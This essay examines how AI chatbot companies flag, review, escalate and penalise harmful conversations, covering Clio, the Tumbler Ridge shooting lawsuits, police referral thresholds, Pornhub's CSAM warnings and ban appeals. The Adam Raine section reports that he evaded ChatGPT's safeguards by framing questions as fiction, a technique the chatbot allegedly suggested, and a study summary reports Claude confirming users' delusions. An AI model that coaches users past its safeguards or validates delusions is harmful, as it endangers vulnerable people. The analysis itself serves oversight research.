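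Hotlines and trusted reporters can act once material leaves the chat. Trusted reporters are specialist organisations to which a platform gives a faster reporting channel. In Britain, Ofcom directs under-18s to Report Remove and adults to the Revenge Porn Helpline, and anyone can report suspected CSAM to the IWF. These services can deal with a generated picture that somebody has posted or sent, but they can't see a private conversation about suicide. SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, objected in January that protection for Grok's victims had again come only after the abuse.

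Expert organisations can also test a chatbot without seeing anyone's conversations. In February 2026, Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Tests like this can show that a system will produce something harmful, but not how often real users ask for it, and testers may not think of a request that later causes a scandal.

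### Alerts to parents

Parents are the nearest thing to a bystander for many teenagers who use a chatbot. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting parents link their ChatGPT account to their child's, but parents can't read the conversations. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case, and OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification.

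An alert can reveal an acute crisis that a teenager has hidden from everyone at home. It is much less suited to slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because no single conversation looks like an emergency. It also works only if the family links the accounts. A teenager can refuse the invitation, use another account, or unlink later, and the parent only gets a notice of the unlinking. If the parent is the source of the danger, an alert could make things worse.

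### Removal requests under the Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic generated images. Platforms that host users' material had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

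That deadline came four months too late for most of Grok's victims. Even an earlier deadline would have helped them only one image at a time, because each request has to identify the image and where it is. At its average rate in early January, Grok would have posted nearly a million more images in the 48 hours X had to answer one request.

The Act works for pictures on public sites that the victim knows about. It has no removal process for text, and a victim cannot identify a picture for removal if it stays in somebody's private chat.

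### Studying conversations without reading them

An AI company can look for patterns across all its conversations, including those that nobody would report, but it is hard to do so without having staff read people's private messages. In December 2024, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described one way to do this, a system called Clio.

Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users, and another check looks for any remaining private information. An analyst might see that thousands of people are asking for help with a visa form, but not who they are or what they wrote. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

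Anthropic used Clio to check its classifiers and found that they missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged harmless questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so someone who read only one would have had nothing to report.

Later research by Anthropic and academic colleagues used the same approach to look for harm that users don't recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion, in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a team that relied on ratings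 would have counted many of them as successes.

The study used a model to judge the potential for harm, and the researchers couldn't follow people to learn what happened to them. Only the company has the conversations, so outsiders depend on it to run the analysis and publish the results.

Clio is least useful for detecting rare, urgent dangers. A hundred thousand lonely users would form a visible group, but one user planning to attack a shopkeeper probably would not. The minimum group size that protects other users' privacy would also hide him.

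## When should a flagged conversation be escalated to a person or to the police?

A classifier might still flag the man planning to attack the shopkeeper, because it scores his conversation separately and doesn't depend on finding a group of similar users. The company then has to decide who should read the conversation, how urgently, and whether to tell anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the escalation process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff review it with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, give it a lower priority, ban the user or send the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. When OpenAI concludes there is "an imminent and credible risk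 of harm to others", it notifies the police. The post doesn't identify who makes that decision, and people suing the company have since made this a central part of their case.

### Which conversation should a reviewer read first?

Meta's review queue prioritizes posts that are spreading fast. A private conversation doesn't spread, so a chatbot company needs another measure of urgency, such as how soon the harm might happen.

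Suppose four flagged conversations are waiting at nine in the morning. The score is the classifier's confidence that the text contains violence or self-harm.

| Conversation | Worst likely outcome | Time left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man asks when a named shopkeeper locks up, and mentions tonight | One death | Hours | 35% |
| A user keeps returning to guns and past school shootings, with no target or date | Many deaths | Unknown | 60% |
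| A teenager wants to hide signs of self-harm from their parents | The teenager's death | Unknown, perhaps days | 80% |
| A novelist wants a more convincing stabbing scene | None | No deadline | 95% |

Ranking by score alone would put the novelist first and the shopkeeper last. The classifier correctly detects violence in the novel, but a reviewer can infer very little from that about whether anyone is in danger.

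It would be better to weigh the severity of the harm by the chance that it is real, and to set the deadline for review by how much time is left. The shopkeeper's case then goes first, even though it is probably a false alarm, because a review tomorrow could be too late. The teenager's case should follow quickly. The conversation about guns is the hardest to place because the possible harm is enormous but the text doesn't indicate when it might happen, so a busy team could keep putting it off for more urgent cases.

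Reviewing this material can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Time magazine reported in 2023 that outsourced workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, had read graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder and suicide to label them for a filter OpenAI was building.

Reviewing chats may be hard in a different way from moderating posts. A moderator often sees a post for a few seconds, while a chat reviewer may read weeks of one person's private thoughts and then have to predict what that person will do. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said his staff start each day aware that one of their decisions could stay with them for life (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). OpenAI's April post describes secure systems, limited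 access and confidentiality rules for reviewers. Those measures protect users, but the post doesn't mention any support for the reviewers.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose again that a company has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them from people seriously planning an attack. Its reviewers spend five minutes on each flagged conversation. They refer 80% of the real cases they see to the police, and wrongly refer one in every thousand harmless conversations they review. The company can set its classifier to flag conversations that score above a high, medium or low threshold.

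| One day | High cut-off | Medium cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 60 | 90 | 98 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 11 | 105 | about 1,040 |
| Real cases referred to the police | 48 | 72 | 78 |
| Innocent people referred to the police | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to medium finds 30 more real cases, and each requires about 300 extra reviews. Lowering it from medium to low finds only eight more, each requiring over 11,000 extra reviews, and the police now hear about more innocent people than dangerous ones. The reviewers are just as careful in all three columns, but they make more mistakes as the cut-off falls because they see far more harmless conversations.

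An extra automated check would reduce the workload but miss some real cases. Human review also reduces users' privacy, a problem social media platforms mostly avoid because their reviewers mostly read posts that people chose to publish. At the low cut-off, staff would read 100,000 harmless private conversations every day.

The company's threshold for reporting a conversation to the police is separate from the classifier's cut-off for sending it to a reviewer. Lowering the cut-off gives reviewers more cases, but it doesn't help if a reviewer reads the right conversation and the company then decides it isn't serious enough to report.

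### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed six people, most of them children, at the town's secondary school, and killed herself. About two dozen others were injured.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. The company decided that what it could see did not meet its test for a referral, which was "credible and imminent planning".

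She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave the details to the police.

The classifier and the review queue both seem to have worked, at least on the first account, since a person read the case eight months before the attack. If OpenAI's decision was wrong, the problem was its test for calling the police.

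That test closely resembles TikTok's, which is to tell the police about specific, credible and imminent threats to life. It suits public threats because someone who posts one usually wants a particular person to see it, so the post tends to identify a target and often a time. A person planning an attack with a chatbot doesn't need to threaten anyone. They may ask about weapons one week and talk about their anger the next, and never mention the place they have in mind because they can get help without naming it.

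Requiring a threat to be imminent is a particular problem, because a threat can be credible long before it is imminent, and a company that bans the user may not see the change. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was about to happen. A social network that bans someone for a threatening post at least removes the post, but when a chatbot company bans someone for planning violence, it loses its best source of information about the plan and leaves the person's intentions unchanged.

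O'Leary's letter announced a more flexible test for referrals. OpenAI now accepts that someone can pose an imminent risk without telling ChatGPT whom they plan to attack, how or when. She wrote that under this test OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, stronger detection of returning users, and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

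According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the revision took place before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by then, reviewing accounts banned for violence under the old ones might have identified this user. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. It would be an easy precaution whenever a company lowers its threshold, because staff have already read these cases and found them worrying.

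The April post says OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible risk", so the company has relaxed what counts as evidence of imminence but kept the requirement. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* accepts that sharing users' conversations with the police raises real privacy concerns, but criticises OpenAI for revealing so little about how its system works.

### Who decided not to call?

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. The plaintiffs include victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. They allege negligence, and some also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the attack. None of the allegations has gone to trial.

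The plaintiffs agree that staff wanted to warn the police, but their accounts differ on who stopped them:

- Two employees reviewed the account, believed it showed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to the claims that McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, describes.
- Thirty complaints filed on 2 September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One of them, by a teacher, alleges that the decision came from the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified it. She makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand.
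- British Columbia's suit, filed on 21 September, blames "management" and claims that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police "could have prevented the tragedy", as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that the province names Altman among those who overruled staff and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

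Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations and politics play no part in their decisions. As Bond quotes him, he didn't say whether reviewers recommended calling the police or who decided against it. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

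The dispute is partly about how to organise escalation. It makes sense for a senior person to check a referral, since reporting someone to the police is serious and a tired reviewer can be wrong. But a senior person from public affairs has reasons to worry about headlines, since a referral that becomes public is embarrassing whether or not it was justified. Companies could reduce the suspicion that publicity influences these decisions by recording who recommended what and giving the final decision to someone with no responsibility for the company's image. Kwon's description suggests that OpenAI thinks it already gives the final decision to such a person.

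Outsiders can't judge the June decision because they haven't seen the conversations. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for them and has asked the court to keep thousands of messages sealed. The decision was indefensible if those messages describe a plan to attack a school, but if they contain a troubled teenager's obsessive questions about guns, it was a hard decision that many careful people might have got wrong.

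### What OpenAI reports to the police now

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't break the total down by country, type of threat or result. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. For now, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new criteria have increased referrals, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

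OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to NCMEC's CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the third quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM that they find, and a reviewer can often recognise it from the file alone, whereas no picture can show that a person is going to commit a murder.

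OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases, one of them about cyberstalking in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

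Counting back 54 days puts the start of his detention at about 20 June, so OpenAI's referral seems to have come before the quarter whose figures it illustrates. The case is also weak evidence of success so far, because although the referral may have saved a child's life, the man's lawyer says he is innocent.

The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious flaw, because investigators need the replies to understand what he meant. The replies might show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, that it had encouraged him, or that he ignored its repeated attempts to calm him down. A threatening post on a social network can often stand alone as evidence, but half of a chatbot conversation is the company's own output, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in leaving out any replies that make its product look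 bad.

Police can also ask for information themselves. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows the company to disclose data without a court order if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its report for that period. In the first half of 2026 it received 28. These numbers are small, probably because the police can't ask about a conversation they don't know exists. A neighbour or teacher who sees a public threat can call the police, but the company may be the only one who can report a threat made in a private chat.

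### Hundreds of flags and no person

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The case apparently never reached a human reviewer, so the failure their complaint describes had nothing to do with the threshold for calling the police.

Tech Policy Press reports the complaint's figures. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Fortune (2025) gives the same totals but also takes them from the lawsuit, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to PPC Land, the parents allege that despite this, no safety protocol ended the conversations or directed Adam to human help.

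The figures, if accurate, show the problem with scoring messages one at a time. A cautious company might send only messages scoring above 90% to a reviewer, which would have given it 23 chances to notice Adam. A company that looked at the whole account could have acted sooner, since dozens of middling scores from one teenager over several months are more worrying than a single high one. Social media platforms routinely add up violations by account in their strike systems. The same approach would work here, as long as the total led to help and not punishment.

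OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In a court filing, it said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts of the chats may be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still answer the next question. Someone who keeps ignoring that advice probably needs a person to step in.

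Adam also got around ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his questions as part of a story, a technique that the complaint says the chatbot suggested. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that OpenAI admitted its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was. Fiction therefore gives people in danger a way to look harmless, in addition to making harmless writers look dangerous.

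The same article reports that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That rule is defensible, partly because a visit from an armed officer can frighten someone in crisis and sometimes ends in violence. The number of referrals would also be overwhelming. Altman has roughly estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, and many more must talk about it and survive.

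A company has options other than doing nothing or calling the police. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents a month after the Raines sued, and said in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These alerts go to someone who knows the user and can sit with them, but the most isolated people may have nobody to name.

The courts haven't settled who is responsible. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a group of San Francisco cases in which families are trying to hold the company legally liable.

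### Does an AI company have a duty to warn?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argues that OpenAI had the same duty as a psychotherapist. California's rule comes from the Tarasoff case, in which the state's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. In 1969 a student had told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

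Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. According to McIntyre, OpenAI and Altman replied on 18 November that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists under California law. That is true and may be enough to win the point in court, but it is less persuasive as a reason for having no duty, because people confide in ChatGPT much as they might in a therapist, and OpenAI benefits when they do.

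There are better reasons to treat therapists and OpenAI differently. A therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and can arrange treatment. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers see only what the software flags. They may not know the person's real name or whether anything in the conversation is true. Two OpenAI reviewers who had read the shooter's messages and thought them credible would be closer to a therapist's position, but they still couldn't question the shooter.

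The therapist's duty might not help the families much anyway. State law now limits it to serious threats against a victim the therapist can reasonably identify. A court would have to decide whether the shooter had threatened people OpenAI could identify, and the messages are still secret. OpenAI's new policy is broader, because it lets the company call the police without knowing who the target is. The psychologist in Tarasoff's case called the police and Tarasoff was still killed, so British Columbia may be wrong to assume that a phone call would have prevented the deaths.

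OpenAI also argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. This defence applies better to the claim that ChatGPT's answers encouraged the attack than to the claim that OpenAI's staff kept quiet about what they had read. In September, the company asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company said the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that they might recover very little under British Columbia's wrongful death law.

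In a separate case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI can't easily argue that it knew nothing about the Tumbler Ridge account, because its staff had reviewed the account. If reading a conversation can make a company liable, the company has an awkward incentive to read fewer of them. Judge Seeborg's reasoning about Meta's advertising checks created the same incentive. US law on CSAM creates a similar one, since companies must report what they find but don't have to look for it.

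Social networks have clearer rules in some places. In the United States, federal law lets communications services disclose a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require them to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to promptly tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the threat isn't imminent. It is less certain whether this duty covers a private conversation with a chatbot, because legislators had in mind services that store material for users.

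Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. The law doesn't require operators to tell the police or a relative, so ChatGPT's hundred suggestions that Adam seek help might have been enough to comply.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the Tumbler Ridge school shooting showed the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report threats. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has called for "strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

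### How much should companies report?

A strict legal duty could easily produce too many reports. A company that faces lawsuits for every missed attack, but no penalty for a mistaken referral, will send the police anything that looks bad. Amazon's million false reports to NCMEC wasted investigators' time but didn't name anyone. A mistaken report of planned violence may bring armed officers to the home of the person it names.

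Such mistakes are more likely with private conversations than with public posts. People use chatbots to write crime novels, to admit to thoughts they are ashamed of and to rage about an employer they will never harm. Some of them are doing what a therapist would encourage. If they come to believe that the police may read what they type, the most troubled may stop talking, and the company would lose the chance to calm them down or direct them to help. This is hard to measure because people who decide not to type anything leave no record.

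Those are good reasons not to report everything, but they don't justify waiting until an attack is imminent. If trained reviewers have read the whole conversation and believe the user may kill someone, the danger to other people should outweigh the user's privacy. How soon the attack might come should determine whether the company calls an emergency line or takes a few days to get a second opinion. A conversation that is merely disturbing should go to a specialist inside the company, and the reviewers should look at the account again if new flags appear.

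The company also needs a suitable place to send a case. For CSAM, NCMEC receives reports from every company and passes them to the right police force. AI companies have no equivalent for threats of violence, so OpenAI went through the FBI to reach Brazil and is now setting up its own contacts in Canada. A shared body could compare reports from different services, and could send a mental health team when police would make things worse. It would also move the decision to people who don't work for the company that made the chatbot.

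## Do warnings, bans and appeals work on people who publish nothing?

Few flagged users will come close to being referred to the police. For the rest, AI companies mostly rely on the same warnings, temporary limits and bans that social media platforms use. The platforms increase these penalties in steps, as in Meta's strike system, so that careless users can learn the rules and only those who keep breaking them lose their accounts.

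Warnings, bans and appeals work on social media because the person wants an audience. A shop with 50,000 followers loses customers during a 30-day ban on posting. A permanent ban also takes away years of posts and a name that people recognised, and a new account starts with no followers. Someone who only talks to a chatbot has much less to lose.

| Platform penalty | What the poster loses | Closest chatbot equivalent |
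|---|---|---|
| Label on a post | Readers' trust | None, because nobody else reads the answer |
| Warning or strike | A clean record | A warning on the screen |
| Loss of features | Reach, or the ability to advertise | More cautious answers for that user |
| Suspension | Contact with an audience | A pause on the account |
| Ban | Followers, old posts and reputation | Saved conversations and a familiar tool |

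A ban can still hurt, since a programmer who uses Claude all day may be unable to finish a job without it. But while a banned YouTuber can't export their subscribers, people banned from Anthropic's consumer plans can still log in to export their data, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. They can switch to a competitor's chatbot the same afternoon, or download an open-weight model, which nobody can suspend.

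AI companies can also refuse a request, which is a milder sanction than a warning or a ban. Social media platforms have no real equivalent. TikTok can block a video before it appears, but the user has already made it and can post it elsewhere. When a model refuses to write something, the user doesn't get the content and isn't accused of anything. Refusals are weak deterrents because rewording a request takes seconds. But a user who is refused fifty times in an evening probably understands the rule, and the company then needs a stronger penalty.

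### From immediate bans to a 24-hour pause

On 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI introduced a graduated response to people who try to use ChatGPT to find CSAM. A warning interrupts them, explains the consequences and directs them to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, though the user can still reach specialist support, as Newsroom America reports. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

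OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a stricter policy. OpenAI immediately banned anyone who uploaded CSAM or tried to generate it, and reported them to NCMEC. It also banned people who tried to make the model write sexual stories about children, and reported them if apparent CSAM was involved.

The two policies mostly cover different conduct. The new warnings are for people looking for material that already exists, while the older policy was mainly about people who upload it or try to make more. They overlap somewhat because the 2025 policy also provided for a ban and a report for all "requests", without separating a request for a picture from a request for help finding one. So some people who would have lost their accounts in 2025 probably now get a warning first.

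That change is defensible. Someone who asks where to find CSAM has not given OpenAI a file that could help the police identify a child, and an immediate ban would end the contact when the company could direct them to treatment. The closest precedent on platforms is the warning that some sites show when a user searches for illegal material. Meta's rules let it remove an account the first time it posts child sexual exploitation, but posting that material is worse than asking where to find it.

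OpenAI announced a similar approach to violence in October. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The plan covers users of all ages. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for pauses too.

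Ending a chat is a small penalty if the user can open another, but it might still interrupt a long conversation that is feeding an obsession. It can also hurt people like the novelist with the stabbing scene, who could lose a working session and, after a few ended chats, access to the account for a while.

Another part of OpenAI's plan may be more useful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused. A dangerous user gets less help but has little reason to leave, so OpenAI can still see their chats, which it couldn't after a ban. More cautious answers also do less harm than a ban if OpenAI is wrong about someone.

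### Four million warnings on Pornhub

The best evidence on warnings comes from the pornography site Pornhub, which in February 2021 began showing British users a warning when they searched for terms associated with CSAM. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that told them such material was illegal and offered to connect them with Stop It Now, an anonymous support service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. The chatbot gave prewritten replies and did not use generative AI. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, used a list of more than 28,000 banned terms to trigger both the warning and the chatbot, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*.

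Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied the project using data up to August 2023. OpenAI later consulted both the charity and Joel Scanlan about its own warnings. The evaluation counted about 4.4 million warnings in all, and searches that triggered one became less common over time:

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning, per 100,000 |
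|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | Warning only, with the chatbot switched off | 88 |

The search rate fell by about a fifth after the chatbot arrived and rose partway back when Aylo switched it off, which suggests that the chatbot helped. But these comparisons are between Julys a year apart, and Aylo had also changed the wording of the warning by the last one. When the chatbot returned in August 2023, the search rate was not statistically different from its level before the chatbot launched, although the data after its return cover only about four weeks. The researchers had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't measure the effect of the warning itself.

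About 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call these the "desist" group, but that name may overstate the warnings' effect. Some of the banned terms were ambiguous, and a person who typed one by accident had no reason to type it again. Most sessions also lasted less than a day. Without a comparison group that saw no warning, nobody can tell how many of these people would have stopped anyway.

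A small group kept searching despite repeated warnings. In about 0.15% of the warned sessions, users triggered eight or more warnings, and they searched for such material no less often at the end than at the beginning.

Far fewer people sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats from 46 people. Some callers wanted to change their behaviour. Others were terrified they were on a police watch list, and a few wanted technical support to get rid of the warning. The chatbot was busiest around 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed. Requests fell over time, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

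Those numbers don't make the project a failure, because a warning costs almost nothing to show and 46 people contacting a specialist service could matter a great deal to the children around them. But a company that offers a route to help should judge that route separately from any effect on searches, and make sure somebody answers at night.

### Would the same warning work in ChatGPT?

The Pornhub project tested a message with no penalty, so it is evidence for OpenAI's warning but not for its 24-hour pause. Pornhub also had legal videos to offer, and many people who arrived looking for CSAM stayed and watched those instead. A user whose ChatGPT account is paused has to go somewhere else, and Scanlan and colleagues already worried that some of Pornhub's users had taken their searches to another site.

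ChatGPT's warnings could be more effective than Pornhub's in one respect, because ChatGPT users often have an account linked to an email address and perhaps a bank card, while Pornhub visitors didn't need an account. A warning reminds those users that the conversation is less private than it felt, and the account makes the threat of a report more believable.

Other research on deterrence is mixed. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* found that most of the offenders interviewed, 14 people, had never seen an online warning. Those who had seen one ignored it. "I carried on," one said. This is a reason for caution about whether warnings work, but a study of offenders would be unlikely to include people whom a warning had stopped early.

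*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, a randomised trial, provides stronger evidence, though about a different problem. It tested messages meant to prevent grooming among high-risk players of an online game, and found that they reduced female players' risks related to sexual abuse. The players were in contact with one another, so a message could also help a potential victim protect herself. In a private chat with an AI model, a warning can only work on the person who wants the material.

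No AI company appears to have published a comparable trial. OpenAI's warnings were less than three weeks old in early December, and the company had not said how many people had seen them or tried again. OpenAI could run a better study than Pornhub's because it can follow accounts over months, while one person could appear as several sessions in Pornhub's data. It could randomly vary the wording or the length of the pause and compare how many users tried again. It still wouldn't know how many had moved to another chatbot.

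### Recognising someone who comes back

A pause or a ban achieves little if the user can quickly open a new account. OpenAI says its investigators look for people who open new accounts after being banned for illegal activity. Its guide for developers recommends comparing usernames, email addresses and device identifiers, and using them to permanently ban people who have broken rules on CSAM. Any of these identifiers can be missing or misleading. A new email address is free, and a family or a school may share one computer, so a company that treats every match as proof will ban innocent people.

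Social networks also have an advantage in spotting banned users who return, because those users usually want their old audience back. Someone banned for harassing a journalist gives themselves away by harassing the same journalist again or adding the same friends. A chatbot user doesn't need to contact anyone, so a careful person can return without leaving that kind of trail. OpenAI's checks missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

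This makes it risky to treat a ban as the end of a case. A ban is probably enough for someone who was trying to get free pictures of celebrities. But if reviewers thought a user might be violent, the company should keep checking for months whether that person has opened a new account, and perhaps ask them to verify their identity before they can open one. Identity checks would also burden everyone who has good reasons to use a chatbot anonymously, so they would be hard to justify for minor violations.

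Banned users can also move to another company's service. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. Sharing these signals makes a justified ban more effective, but it could also spread a mistaken ban to services the user has never misused.

### How often do companies get it wrong?

A penalty is fair only if the user knows that it happened, why it happened and how to challenge it. Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form, which they can open only while logged in to the banned account. It promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline.

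Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest results. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's February 2025 edition, its August 2025 edition and its report on late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
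| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. Some bans are for opening an account in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, or for other breaches of its terms, so the total is not a count of harmful users. Child abuse accounts for only a small share of the bans, since Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the same six months. A large sweep against fake accounts and accounts in unsupported countries could explain both the number of bans and a higher rate of mistakes, but this is a guess.

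The share of bans that were wrong may be higher or lower than the 11% of appeals that succeeded. People who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, which pushes the success rate up. But more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal, and some of them were surely innocent. A wrongly banned chatbot user may not bother to appeal if opening a new account or switching to another chatbot is easier than filling in a form, while a social media user who has lost 50,000 followers has a much stronger reason to do so.

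Meta publishes a more useful number, a precision figure that covers enforcement actions whether or not anyone appealed. For Facebook it is about 91%. If Anthropic's bans were equally accurate, about a million of the 11.4 million would have been mistakes, roughly 24 times as many as it overturned. The comparison is rough, because Meta's figure includes removals of individual posts and Anthropic may be far more accurate. Anthropic could show how accurate its bans are by having people review a random sample and publishing the result.

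The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell users why their accounts have been suspended or closed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes bans alongside automated detection and user reports, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai. A person banned over an ordinary private chat may not have the same right to an explanation.

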